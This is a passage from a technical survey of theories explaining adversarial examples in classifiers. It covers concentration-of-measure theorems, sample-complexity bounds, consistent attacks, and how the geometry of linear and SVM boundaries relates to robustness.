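The classifier is right everywhere if and only if every coefficient α lies between 0.59 (1/1.3²) and 1. Suppose half the coefficients are 0.3 and half are 1.3, all outside that range. For a random inner point, the squared coordinates add up to 1 and divide almost evenly between the two halves, so the weighted sum is about 0.8. For a random outer point it is about 1.35. The classifier gets both points right, and it would misclassify a random inner point less than once in a billion tries. But an attacker can shrink the coordinates with small coefficients and enlarge the others. Moving the point about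 0.21 along the inner sphere is enough to raise the weighted sum to 1.

When Gilmer and colleagues trained the quadratic network on 50 million points, every coefficient was in the right range and the network had no adversarial examples. When they trained it on only one million points, the network again made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were wrong. Errors also appeared when they started training from correct coefficients, because training reduces the average loss and does not directly guard against the worst case.

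An SVM with the kernel (x·z)² can produce the same kind of boundary, so it could also represent the perfect solution. A linear SVM could not, because the two classes have the same average. The best flat boundary classifies only about 53% of the points correctly.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another classifier that does well on this task. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost exactly 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere are 1.84 apart. The classifier links every pair of points closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41, which joins all the inner points into one cluster and leaves the outer points isolated. A slight change to a new point does not alter its links, so its label stays the same. The paper argues that this classifier needs only a modest amount of training data to be nearly perfect, even under attack. The geometry links errors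 to adversarial examples without forcing a learner to make errors.

### Other data that behave like the sphere

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the result to every concentrated distribution, including those for which the sets with the smallest neighbourhoods are unknown. They used the concentration function α(b), which is the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from a set holding at least half of all inputs. If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error.

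For the proof, suppose that at least half of the inputs were farther than b from every error. By the definition of the concentration function α, all but a share α(b) of inputs would then lie within b of some input in that half. The errors make up more than α(b) of inputs, so at least one error would also lie within b of an input in that half, which contradicts the assumption. More than half of the inputs must therefore lie within b of an error, and applying the concentration function again shows that a little extra distance brings in nearly all the rest.

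For many standard distributions, α(b) shrinks about as fast as exp(−c × b² × d), where c is a constant and distances are scaled so that inputs are typically about 1 apart. Mahloujifar and colleagues list the sphere, the normal distribution, and the evenly filled cube and ball. For each of these, if a classifier's error rate is fixed, most inputs lie within a distance on the order of 1/√d of an error. To avoid this, the error rate would have to shrink exponentially with d. Their list also includes the set of all rotations of a space, and *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies similar geometry to image networks with random weights.

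The result also covers inputs whose features are independent of one another, if distance means the number of features changed. With 900 such features and an error rate of 1%, changing at most 92 of them is enough to turn 99% of inputs into errors. With 90,000 features it takes at most 911, which is about 1% of them. However, neighbouring pixels in a photograph and words in an email are far from independent.

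Mahloujifar and colleagues count a changed input as an error if the classifier labels it wrongly, even if the change also altered its true class. If an attacker turns a picture of a panda into a picture of a wombat and the classifier still labels it a panda, the attack counts as a success under the theorem, though the new picture is not an adversarial example in the strict sense. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that their definition agrees with the strict one in settings such as image recognition, where a small perturbation does not change the true class.

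The theorem does not cover an isolated cluster that the classifier gets entirely wrong. If the cluster holds 1% of inputs, the other 99% are more than half, so α(b) is at least 1% for any b smaller than the gap between the cluster and the other inputs, and the error rate does not exceed α(b).

*Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) proves, for some concentrated distributions, not only that nearby errors exist but that an attacker can find one in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the dimension, provided that errors are not vanishingly rare.

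### Theorems that need no errors

Even a classifier that makes no errors has to divide the inputs into regions, one for each label. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) starts from this fact. If a classifier assigns at least two labels to points on a high-dimensional sphere, then at least one label's region covers no more than half of the sphere. The points outside that region make up at least half, and in high dimensions nearly every point on the sphere is close to a set that large. Most points in the region are therefore a short distance from a point with a different label.

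Their theorem for the sphere concerns a class whose label covers at most half of it. A random member of that class is either misclassified already or within ε of a point with another label, with a probability of at least

1 − V × 0.63 × exp(−(d − 1) × ε² ÷ 2).

V is the highest density of the class divided by the density it would have if spread evenly over the sphere. The theorem needs V because geometry limits only the area of the safe region, and a class could be concentrated in that small area. If a class evenly fills half of the 900-dimensional sphere, V is 2, and at least 98.6% of its members are misclassified or within 0.1 of another label. If V is above 143, the theorem guarantees nothing at a distance of 0.1.

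A second theorem covers images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, which fill a cube. Under an L2 limit, the probability is at least

1 − U × exp(−2π × ε²) ÷ (2π × ε),

where U is the highest density of the class in the cube. Suppose a class of 900-pixel images evenly fills half of the cube, so that U is 2. A change of length 1 then reaches another label from more than 99.9% of the images that the classifier gets right, while two random images in the cube are about 12 apart.

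The result is much weaker if the class is more compact. If every pixel stays within half of its range, U is 2 to the power 900, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε is about 10. Two typical images of that class are about 6 apart, so a change of length 10 is not small. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of the cube, and Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know their exact density. They also showed, with enlarged MNIST digits, that the density can rise as pixels are added.

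The guarantee also depends on the norm used to measure the change. Suppose a classifier labels an image by whether one particular pixel is brighter than 0.5. If that pixel's brightness is evenly distributed, the average distance to the boundary is 0.25 in both the L2 and the L-infinity norm, however many other pixels there are. That distance is tiny compared with the L2 length of a large image, but it changes the pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white. The cube theorem therefore gives no guarantee for L-infinity that improves with dimension, and Shafahi and colleagues found sets that come close to the theorem's limit. They also have a version for attackers who change only a few pixels. In the example where the class fills half the cube, changing 74 of the 900 pixels is enough for 99% of images.

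Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), two of whom had earlier bounded the robustness of linear classifiers, used a different method to reach a general result in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*. They assumed that a generator makes each image from a list of k random numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution, as some neural networks do to produce synthetic photographs. They also assumed that the generator is smooth, meaning that lists a distance s apart give images at most L × s apart, for some constant L.

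A classifier that divides the images into regions also divides the lists into regions. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains that, for normally distributed points, the sets with the smallest neighbourhoods are half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a hyperplane. Fawzi and colleagues used this to prove that if no label covers more than half of the images, at least 83% of images lie within 2L of an image with a different label that the generator can also produce.

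Suppose L is 1 and the images are scaled so that their average length is √k, the typical length of a list of k random numbers. The change is then about 2% of an image's length when k is 10,000, and about 20% when k is 100. The result does not depend on the number of pixels, so "high-dimensional" here refers to the number of independent ways images vary.

Fawzi and colleagues ran experiments with image generators that take 100 random numbers as input, and found the networks much more fragile than the theorem required. For photographs of house numbers, the theorem guaranteed that a change of at most 36% of the average image length would alter the label of a quarter of the images. For ResNet-18, a deep network, a change of 1.1% was enough. For the small photographs in CIFAR-10, the limit was 10%, but about 0.02% was enough for ordinary networks and 0.2% for one trained on attacked images. The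 researchers point out that their estimate of L may make these limits too high. Even so, the theorem leaves most of the fragility of these networks unexplained.

Neither pair of theorems guarantees that the true class stays the same when an input changes slightly. Fawzi and colleagues applied their result to human vision, which also divides images into classes. They reasoned that if small changes don't fool people, a smooth generator that takes a very long list of numbers as input can't be a correct model of natural images. For a perfect classifier, the theorem shows only that the true classes lie close together.

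### Accurate and steady under noise, but open to attack

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton and colleagues set out to explain how a classifier can be accurate, resist random noise and still be open to attack on almost every input. They start with two classes and a linear classifier. Each class lies inside its own ball of radius 1, with a density at most A times the uniform density on that ball. Suppose the balls' centres are 0.1 apart and the classifier's boundary is the hyperplane midway between them, 0.05 from each centre.

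In two dimensions, with evenly filled discs, this classifier would be right only about 53% of the time. In 10,000 dimensions, a point typically differs from its centre by only about 0.01 in the direction that matters, so almost every point lies on the correct side, about 0.05 from the boundary. With h for the distance from each centre to the boundary, the theorems give

- an error rate of at most ½ × A × (1 − h²)^(d/2);
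- a share of points that withstand every attack of length δ of at most ½ × A × (1 − (δ − h)²)^(d/2);
- a probability of at most A × (1 − (h ÷ (1 + δ))²)^(d/2) that random noise of length up to δ leads to a wrong answer.

For evenly filled balls, A is 1. The error rate is then below 2 in a million, and fewer than 2 in a million points withstand every attack of length 0.1. Random noise up to five times as long as that attack causes a wrong answer less than 0.4% of the time. The best attack has the same direction for every point in a class, so one perturbation works on nearly the whole class.

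Whether these attacks cause real mistakes is less clear. Moving one ball by 0.1 places it exactly on top of the other. A point moved that far lands where a member of the other class would be, so the classifier's new answer is reasonable. The model explains why random noise doesn't reveal how close a boundary is, but it doesn't show that the boundary is in the wrong place.

Sutton and colleagues then stop assuming that the data lie in balls and allow the boundary to bend, provided that it never bends too steeply away from a plane. The conclusions now depend on how the data are distributed around that plane, so the general result doesn't imply that every dataset is vulnerable. They also describe a case in which typical points get closer to the boundary as dimensions are added. Random noise then keeps causing errors, so a noise test would reveal the weakness, which is hidden only when a small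 gap separates the data from the boundary.

They found the same pattern in networks trained to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In the median case, the network was right on 95.8% of test images, and their attack succeeded on 90%. For each image they could attack, they tried 2,000 random changes up to twice as long as the attack. At least one of these changed the network's answer on only 0.17% of those images. The figure rose to 2.6% for changes up to five times as long as the attack, and to 41% for changes up to ten times as long. For ResNet50, another deep network, which was tested on the larger ImageNet photographs, changes up to ten times as long affected only 2.5% of the images, as one would expect if random noise has less effect in higher dimensions.

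### How far the theorems bind an SVM

| Theorem | Data | What it starts from | Measure of the change | Is the true class preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Spread evenly over a sphere | An error set; the smaller it is, the farther away it can be | L2 | Yes, because the whole sphere is one class |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated distribution | An error rate above α(b) | The distance in which the data are concentrated | Not necessarily, but the changed input is misclassified |
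| Shafahi and colleagues | Limited density on a sphere or cube | A label covering at most half of the space | L2 and others; weak for L-infinity on the cube | Not necessarily |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Images from a smooth generator | Labels that each cover at most half of the images, in the simple version | Any norm in which the generator is smooth | Not necessarily |
| Sutton and colleagues, two balls | Limited density in two overlapping balls | A flat boundary midway between the centres | L2 | Not necessarily |

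None of these conditions depends on how the classifier was trained, so the same limits apply to an SVM that meets them as to a neural network. A kernel doesn't help, because the theorems use distance in input space. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that a single perturbation can fool two different classifiers. If an SVM and a network disagree on 2% of images and no class is too common, then for at least 79% of images, some perturbation no longer than 2L changes both classifiers' answers.

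Under some of these theorems, flat boundaries are the most robust. A hemisphere has the smallest neighbourhood of any set covering half of a sphere, so if two labels share the sphere equally, no boundary is more robust than a flat one through the centre. Even then, half of the points on the 900-dimensional sphere are within about 0.022 of the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues found that the most robust boundary for their random lists is also flat, a hyperplane. They compared it with a checkerboard of alternating labels. With lists of 100 numbers, a change of 0.05 to the list crosses the hyperplane in about 4% of cases and a line of the checkerboard in more than 99%. These results differ from the argument from linear scoring, in which linearity causes the weakness. However, a boundary that is flat for the random lists may be strongly curved for the pixels.

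The theorems of Gilmer and colleagues and of Mahloujifar and colleagues start from a classifier's error set, so they don't apply to a classifier with no errors, such as the quadratic network trained on 50 million points. The theorems that start from the classifier's regions still apply to it in principle, but they don't distinguish a mistake from a correct response to a real change of class. The error-set theorems do apply to an SVM with an error rate of 1% if its data are concentrated. Whether real data are concentrated enough has to be measured. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set, containing 1% of the digits, that was about five times as far from a typical digit as the errors of an ordinary network.

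## The argument that sparse training data leaves the boundary misplaced

The theorems about geometry do not explain why a classifier makes errors. Another explanation is that the training data are sparse. When a learner has few examples relative to the number of dimensions, its estimate of the right weights contains an error in nearly every direction. On ordinary inputs these errors mostly cancel, so clean accuracy stays high, but an attacker can choose a perturbation that makes them add up.

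### Learning from a single example

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a case simple enough to work out by hand. It has two equally common classes whose means are negatives of each other. Each input is its class mean plus independent, normally distributed noise in each feature.

Suppose two classes are described by 10,000 features. Each feature has a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 5. The sign of a single feature matches the class only 58% of the time. The ideal classifier adds up all the features, each with a weight of 1. The sum averages 10,000 for one class and −10,000 for the other, and noise typically shifts it by only about 500, so this classifier almost never makes a mistake.

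Suppose a learner has seen one example, from the positive class, and uses that example as its weights. Each weight is 1 plus an error of about 5. For a new positive input, the means contribute 1 × 1 for each feature, or 10,000 in all. The errors in the weights multiply the noise in the new input to give terms of about 25 each, but their signs are random, so they add up to only about 25 × √10,000 = 2,500. With the smaller terms included, the score has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier errs on about 6 clean inputs in 100,000.

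An L-infinity attacker moves each feature against the sign of its weight, so the errors in the weights no longer cancel. The average size of a weight is 4.07, nearly all of it error, so changing every feature by ε shifts the score by about 40,700 × ε. A change of 0.25 per feature, a twentieth of the ordinary noise, flips the classification of a typical input. The ideal classifier withstands changes of up to about 1.0 per feature. When the attacker can change each feature by 0.5, the learned classifier misclassifies all but about 3 in 100,000 inputs, while the ideal one still makes practically no errors.

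The attack also doesn't change the true class. Only 58% of the learned weights have the right sign, so the attacker pushes 58% of the features towards the other class and 42% away from it. The ideal classifier's score therefore falls by only about 4%, from 10,000 to 9,600.

A learner with n examples can multiply each by its label, +1 or −1, and average the results. The error in each weight then shrinks to 5/√n. With 100 examples the error is 0.5, and flipping the classification of a typical input requires changing each feature by 0.99, almost the same as for the ideal classifier.

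### An SVM with few examples

Averaging is not how an SVM learns, but on data like these the results are nearly the same. Nakayama (2026), in *Outliers and the Hard-Margin Linear SVM in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings*, restates a 2017 result about the basic linear SVM. The weights of an SVM are a weighted sum of its training examples, and usually only the examples nearest the boundary count. If the number of dimensions grows while the number of examples stays fixed, all the examples end up about equally near the boundary, and the SVM gives equal weight to every example of a class. Its weight vector then points from one class average to the other. (The rest of Nakayama's paper is about outliers in the training data, which is a separate problem.)

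The same analysis gives the margin. Let Δ be the squared distance between the class means, T the variances of all features added together, and n the number of examples in each class. Then

training margin ≈ ½ × √(Δ + 2T/n).

In the example with 10,000 features, Δ is 40,000 and T is 250,000. An SVM trained on one example of each class has an L2 margin of about 367, but a typical new input is only about 27 from its boundary, compared with 100 from the ideal boundary. With 50 examples of each class, the training margin shrinks to about 112 and the distance for new inputs grows to about 89. The training margin, which the SVM maximises, shrinks as the classifier becomes more robust because with few examples most of the margin comes from noise that happens to separate those examples.

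### A limit for every learning method

A cleverer method might be expected to learn a robust classifier from a single example. Schmidt and colleagues proved that in their model none can, if the dimension is high enough and the learner knows nothing about the class means in advance. They let the noise grow in proportion to d^(1/4), which is slow enough for one example to give a clean error rate below 1%. If the learner has fewer than some constant times

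ε² × √d ÷ log d

examples, its expected error rate under an L-infinity attack of size ε is at least ½ × (1 − 1/d). A classifier that gives the same answer to every input has a robust error rate of ½, so almost nothing that the learner has learned is of use under attack.

The proof in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* assumes that each coordinate of the class mean is drawn at random from a normal distribution, and calculates what a learner can infer about it from n examples. When n is small compared with the noise variance σ², the best guess at a coordinate typically has a size of about √n/σ, and the largest of d such guesses is about √(2 log d) times bigger. If ε is at least that large, the attacker can subtract the whole best guess from every positive input and add it to every negative one. This leaves only the part of the mean that the examples give no information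 about, which is equally likely to point either way, so nobody who has only the training data can tell the two classes apart.

Averaging needs about ε² × √d examples to reach a robust error rate of 1%, for any ε between about d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. A plain linear rule is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the best possible method, and in this model a neural network has no advantage over an SVM. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples "should not necessarily be seen as a shortcoming of specific classification methods".

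Prior knowledge can take the place of data, however. Someone who knew that every coordinate of the mean was either +1 or −1 could round the learned weights to those values. In the case above, 500 training examples would give a 96% chance of getting all 10,000 signs right, and the rounded weights would then match the ideal classifier exactly.

The theorem also complicates the usual definition of sparse data as a low ratio of examples to dimensions, n/d. The number of examples needed grows with √d, much more slowly than d. The learner with 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions has an n/d of only 0.01, yet its classifier is almost as robust as the ideal one. In this model, the important comparison is between the error in each weight, σ/√n, and the true weight, and n/d alone doesn't determine how they compare.

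### The contrast with binary features

By 2018, some classifiers for MNIST digits had reached around 90% accuracy under large L-infinity attacks, which seemed to conflict with the lower bound. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so Schmidt and colleagues built a second model, the Bernoulli model, in which every feature is either +1 or −1. The two classes have opposite sign patterns, and each feature of an input matches the pattern of its class with probability ½ + τ.

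With 10,000 features and a τ of 0.1, each feature matches the true pattern for its class with probability 0.6. A linear classifier that uses a single example as its weights has a typical score of 400, with a standard deviation of 100, so it misclassifies about 3 clean inputs in 100,000. Because all its weights have size 1, a change of 400 ÷ 10,000 = 0.04 per feature is enough to flip its classification of a typical input. Even the best linear classifier, which uses the true pattern as its weights, has a typical score of 2,000, so a change of 0.2 per feature has the same effect.

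A classifier that first replaces each feature by its sign does much better. Any change smaller than 1 leaves every sign the same, so the attack has no effect. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with this nonlinear step, a single example is enough for a robust error rate of at most 1%. Without it, any method that learns a linear classifier needs on the order of √d examples, up to logarithmic factors, when the attack is comparable in size to τ. In the Gaussian model, by contrast, no method could make up for the missing data.

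Their experiments with neural networks are consistent with this. On photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy leveled off with fewer training examples than robust accuracy did. On MNIST, adding a thresholding step greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness and gave nearly the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1. MNIST is therefore an unusually easy test of L-infinity robustness.

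### Attacks that leave the true score unchanged

Schmidt and colleagues count any change of answer within the permitted distance as an error. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2026), Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro isolated the attacks that exploit only the learner's mistakes. They assumed that a true linear rule with weights w⋆ determines the classes, perhaps with some randomness, and that a learner has learned different weights ŵ. They call an attack consistent if it flips the learned classifier's answer but leaves the true score w⋆·x unchanged. Such an attack must be perpendicular to w⋆, so it can exploit only the part of ŵ that is perpendicular to w⋆.

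Under an L2 limit of ε, a consistent attack on an input x exists if and only if

ε × (length of the perpendicular part of ŵ) ≥ |ŵ·x|.

For other norms, the minimum dual norm of ŵ − μw⋆ over all numbers μ replaces the length. The condition does not depend on the data distribution. If ŵ points exactly along w⋆, the left side is zero and no consistent attack of any size can succeed.

The last column of this table is calculated from the condition, for the Gaussian example with 10,000 features. The middle column shows the smallest change per feature for an attacker without that constraint.

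| Training examples | Any attack | Attack that keeps the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 1.0 | None exists |

With one training example, consistent attacks, which keep the true score unchanged, need a change almost as small as unrestricted attacks do. As the training set grows, the distance for unrestricted attacks levels off at 1.0, because a change of that size moves a typical input to the true boundary. The distance for consistent attacks keeps growing in proportion to √n. More data corrects the misplaced boundary but does not move the classes farther apart.

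If the inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the share of inputs open to a consistent attack has an exact formula. For the L2 norm, with features that are independent and scaled so that inputs have a length of about 1, it becomes

2Φ(ε × √d × sin a) − 1,

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t, and a is the angle between ŵ and w⋆. When the true labels contain no randomness, the angle also fixes the clean error rate, which is a divided by 180 degrees. This table gives the share of inputs open to attack when ε is 0.1, a tenth of the typical length of an input.

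| Clean error rate | 100 features | 10,000 features | 1,000,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 25% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.25% | 2.5% | 25% |

As features are added, √d grows without limit, so the share tends to 100% unless the angle is exactly zero. Typical scores shrink, as they do with random weights, but the attacker's effect on them does not. Vilucchio and colleagues note that a classifier with only a few nonzero weights can behave differently under some norms.

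The attack in the table is strong for this kind of data, though. The classes touch, and with 10,000 features a typical input is only about 0.01 from the true boundary, so an unrestricted attack of length 0.1 would flip nearly every answer of even a perfect classifier. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore shrink the L2 attack in proportion to 1/√d for their main results. At ε = 1/√d the formula no longer contains the dimension, and a classifier with a clean error rate of 1% is open to consistent attack on 2.5% of inputs, whether the inputs have a hundred features or a million.

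The formula counts every flip, including those that turn a wrong answer into a right one, so Vilucchio and colleagues also defined two error rates. The consistent robust error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong either before or after a consistent attack. The consistent boundary error leaves out inputs it got wrong before the attack. Both are conservative, because an attacker who only has to preserve the true class could also move an input partway towards the true boundary.

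They then calculated how these rates depend on the amount of data as n and d grow in a fixed ratio. As n/d increased, both consistent error rates and the ordinary robust error rate fell steadily under L2 and L-infinity attacks. Simulations with 500 dimensions agreed closely with the theory. The consistent robust error fell faster than the ordinary one, as expected if extra data mainly corrects the direction of the weights.

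The consistent errors do not reach zero at any finite ratio n/d. Better tuning can reduce the part of the misalignment that comes from the training method. The rest comes from the data, because even the best possible estimate of w⋆ has an error that shrinks only in proportion to d/n. Vilucchio and colleagues call consistent attacks irreducible for this reason, but only when the true weights vary continuously. If the true weights can take only certain values, or if most are zero, a learner may recover them exactly above some critical amount of data, much as in the example of rounding to +1 and −1.

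### The effect of adding parameters

People often suspect that a classifier with more parameters than it needs is easier to attack. Vilucchio and colleagues studied this using a model in which d hidden quantities determine the true class. The learner sees p features, which are noisy versions of those quantities. When p is larger than d, the extra features contain only noise. The attacker changes the hidden quantities, not the features.

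Adding features lowered the consistent robust error but slightly raised the consistent boundary error. The two rates differ by exactly the clean error rate, so the larger classifiers got more clean inputs right, but some of the newly correct answers were easy to flip. Both trends reverse when features vastly outnumber examples. The learned weights then have almost no connection with the true ones, so the classifier makes more mistakes on clean inputs and has fewer correct answers for an attacker to flip.

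A two-layer neural network showed the same general trends on the same artificial data. However, the benefit depends on what the attacker can change. A classifier in this model can put much of its weight on the additional features, which changes to the hidden quantities do not affect. This does not hinder an attacker who can change the features directly, such as someone editing the pixels of an image.

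### Directions that the data do not use

In the models so far, the data vary in every direction. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, and may hardly vary at all in most. Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2018), in *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence*, argued that this is enough to make a linear classifier fragile. If the data occupy only M of N dimensions, training fixes the boundary within those M dimensions and leaves the weights in the other N − M unconstrained. They reasoned that those weights will be essentially random, and that with enough of them the boundary will almost certainly pass close to the data in some unused direction. Their argument was intuitive, and they gave no proof.

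A small example shows how sparse data could misplace the boundary. Suppose one feature is +1 or −1 according to the class, and 899 others are zero in every training example. Training by gradient descent raises the weight of the first feature to 3 but never changes the other weights, because a weight has no effect on the score when its feature is zero. If those weights started at 0.1 or −0.1 at random, they stay there. The classifier is right on every clean input, yet changing each feature by 3 ÷ (3 + 89.9), or 0.032, can move any clean input to the boundary. If the unused weights were zero, the required change would be 1.

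Weights that the data leave unconstrained are not necessarily random, however. The weights of a linear SVM are a weighted sum of its training examples, so they are exactly zero for any feature that is zero throughout the training set. The same is true of gradient descent that starts from zero and of logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights. Bortolussi and Sanguinetti's argument therefore depends on how a method sets the weights that the data don't determine, and it doesn't apply to a standard SVM whose data lie exactly in a subspace (a flat set of lower dimension through the origin).

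The problem does affect many neural networks, because they start from random weights. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that a two-layer network trained on data confined to a linear subspace can still have a steep slope perpendicular to that subspace, and the slope is steeper when the data occupy fewer dimensions. If the input has d dimensions and a length of about √d, the perturbation that changes the answer can then be as short as some power of log d. More examples from the same subspace would not help, because they contain no information about the unused directions. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) had suggested for the same reason that a classifier might remain open to attack even if its training set grew without limit.

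A robust classifier for such data still exists if an accurate and robust one exists for the occupied dimensions alone. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves that changing a classifier to ignore the empty features never increases its robust error, whatever the norm. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for data in which each class lies close to its own low-dimensional subspace. Low-dimensional data can therefore make robustness easier to achieve, although it can also make a carelessly designed method fragile.

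Real data probably vary slightly in the minor directions, in which case even an SVM will put some weight there. Vilucchio and colleagues found that, among classifiers equally well aligned with the truth, those with errors in their weights along the directions where the data vary least were more vulnerable. Wang, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Tail Geometry and Statistical Efficiency of Adversarial Ramp Fitting*, calculated how much weight ends up in such directions. Their linear classifier minimises a loss similar to an SVM's but capped at 1 for each example, and some of its features are pure noise with a small variance. With unlimited data and a positive attack size in training, the best classifier gives the noise features no weight.

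With finite data, the classifier puts some weight on noise features, which misplaces the boundary. The main setting had one useful feature and 32 noise features, each with a standard deviation of 0.15. With 8,192 training examples, the theory predicts that the noise features together carry weight of length about 0.025, when the whole weight vector has length 1. Simply averaging the examples would leave about 0.005. The predicted squared weight on noise is therefore 28 times what averaging would give, and the simulations gave a factor of 26.6. Part of the reason is that the loss responds only to examples within a certain range of margins, which held about 19% of the data.

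The weight on noise fell in proportion to 1/√n and shrank as the noise features varied less, so directions with almost no variation were not especially dangerous in absolute terms. The theory holds the number of features fixed while the number of examples grows, so it has little bearing on sparse data, a case Wang and colleagues leave open. Their paper is a preprint, and they disclose that ChatGPT and Codex helped develop the proofs.

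### What more data can correct

Extra examples help when the learner's estimate is noisy and each new example contains information about the right weights, but not when the limitation is the classifier's form. A linear SVM trained on all the vertical and horizontal line images still classifies them by brightness, and the best linear classifier in the Bernoulli model fails against perturbations of 0.2 per feature however much training data there is.

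Adversarial training, in which the learner trains on attacked inputs, is one possible substitute for more examples. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analysed it for least squares, a linear method that fits numbers instead of classes. Training against L2 attacks behaved like ordinary training with a penalty on squared weights, whose strength adapts during training. Once training converges, the result is the same as ordinary least squares with a fixed penalty. At least in this setting, adversarial training adds no information about the true weights. It limits how closely the learner fits the noise, just as regularisation does when it limits the tilting of an SVM's boundary.

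The amount of data a learner needs also depends on how flexible its classifier is. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) considered classifiers that can draw a boundary of any shape. With unlimited data, adversarial training with attacks of size ε puts the boundary within a distance proportional to ε of the best possible one, if that best boundary is smooth and the classes separate clearly enough around it. With finite data, their guarantee requires on the order of (1/ε)ᵏ examples, where k is between 1.5 × d and 3 × d and d is the number of features. For only 10 features and an ε of 0.1, that is between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ examples.

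These numbers are enough for the guarantee and may be more than necessary. But Morris and colleagues also give a rough argument that a learner needs at least one example in every region of width ε, or about 10¹⁰ examples in the same case. A linear SVM doesn't need this many because it has only one weight per feature to estimate. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel can have a far more complicated boundary, so it may need a much larger training set than a linear SVM to be robust, unless the kernel or the regularisation keeps the boundary simple.

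## The argument that vulnerability depends on the data and the learner

Some researchers argue that a classifier's vulnerability to adversarial attack comes from where the classes lie and how the learner fits its boundary to them, and that high dimension alone is not enough to cause it. They point to problems with thousands of features on which a plain linear SVM has no adversarial examples. In their view, a different dataset or training setting can therefore remove the vulnerability.

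### A task on which a linear SVM is safe

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, trained a linear SVM on two classes of 5,000 images each. Each image had 100 by 100 pixels, or 10,000 features. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained SVM separated new images perfectly. Its weights were near zero over the left half and nearly equal over the right.

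An attacker has to lighten all 5,000 pixels of a black right half from 0 to 0.5 to bring the image to the SVM's decision boundary. This change has an L2 distance of about 35, and a person would also place the resulting grey half midway between the classes. A second change of the same size turns the right half white, and the SVM is then correct to change its answer.

Small changes still add up here, as Goodfellow and colleagues said they would. If each weight on the right half is 1, changing every pixel by 0.1 moves the score by 500. That is too little to change the image's class, because the evidence for the class adds up over the same pixels and gives an unchanged image a score of magnitude 2,500. The theorems about geometry don't help the attacker either. The cube theorem gives no guarantee here because all the images in a class have the same right half, so the class fills only an infinitely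 thin slice of the cube of possible images.

Tanay and Griffin drew a strict condition from this case. It involves reflecting each image across the decision boundary, so that it lands equally far away on the other side. By their definition, a linear classifier has no adversarial examples if and only if the reflection of each class is exactly the other class. Real classes will hardly ever satisfy this. The condition also counts a reflected image as adversarial however far it has moved, so failing the condition doesn't show that a small attack exists.

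Tanay and Griffin conceded that the task is very artificial. It is also about as easy as a task can be, since any one of 5,000 pixels reveals the class. But it still refutes the claim that every linear classifier with many features is vulnerable.

### Perturbations that people can see

Tanay and Griffin objected that the perturbations Goodfellow and colleagues used to fool linear models on handwritten digits are easy to see. Tanay and Griffin's own linear SVM, which classified 3s and 7s, did not misclassify 99% of test digits until the perturbation reached an L2 length of 4.6. Goodfellow had described a smaller length, 3.96, as enough to include both a natural 3 and a natural 7.

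Unlike Goodfellow and colleagues, Tanay and Griffin also thought that a person could interpret the perturbation that fools the linear model, because it closely resembles the average 3 minus the average 7. The perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet was a fine-grained pattern with no recognisable meaning. They concluded that the weakness of linear models on digits does little to explain why deep networks fail on changes nobody can see.

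This is a good objection to treating the two weaknesses as one, but it does not make the linear SVM safe, because people can see a perturbation and still read the digit underneath. If the digit is still a 3, the SVM's new answer is wrong in the strict sense.

### How a boundary tilts

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class whose average is closer. Its weight vector points from one class average to the other. They measured any other linear classifier by its deviation angle, the angle between its weight vector and that one. Their later article, *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, shows why the angle matters. If the two classes have equally many training examples, then

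average L2 distance to the boundary = ½ × distance between the class averages × cos(deviation angle),

where a misclassified example counts as a negative distance. Fawzi and colleagues' upper limit for a linear classifier without errors is the case where the angle is zero.

A boundary can tilt a long way without changing any labels if the data do not vary in the direction of the tilt, as in Petersen and Zech's example with all the data on one line. If the data vary slightly in that direction, a few labels change. Tanay and Griffin worked out a case with normally distributed data whose variance is 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the data but cuts the typical distance to the boundary to about a sixth.

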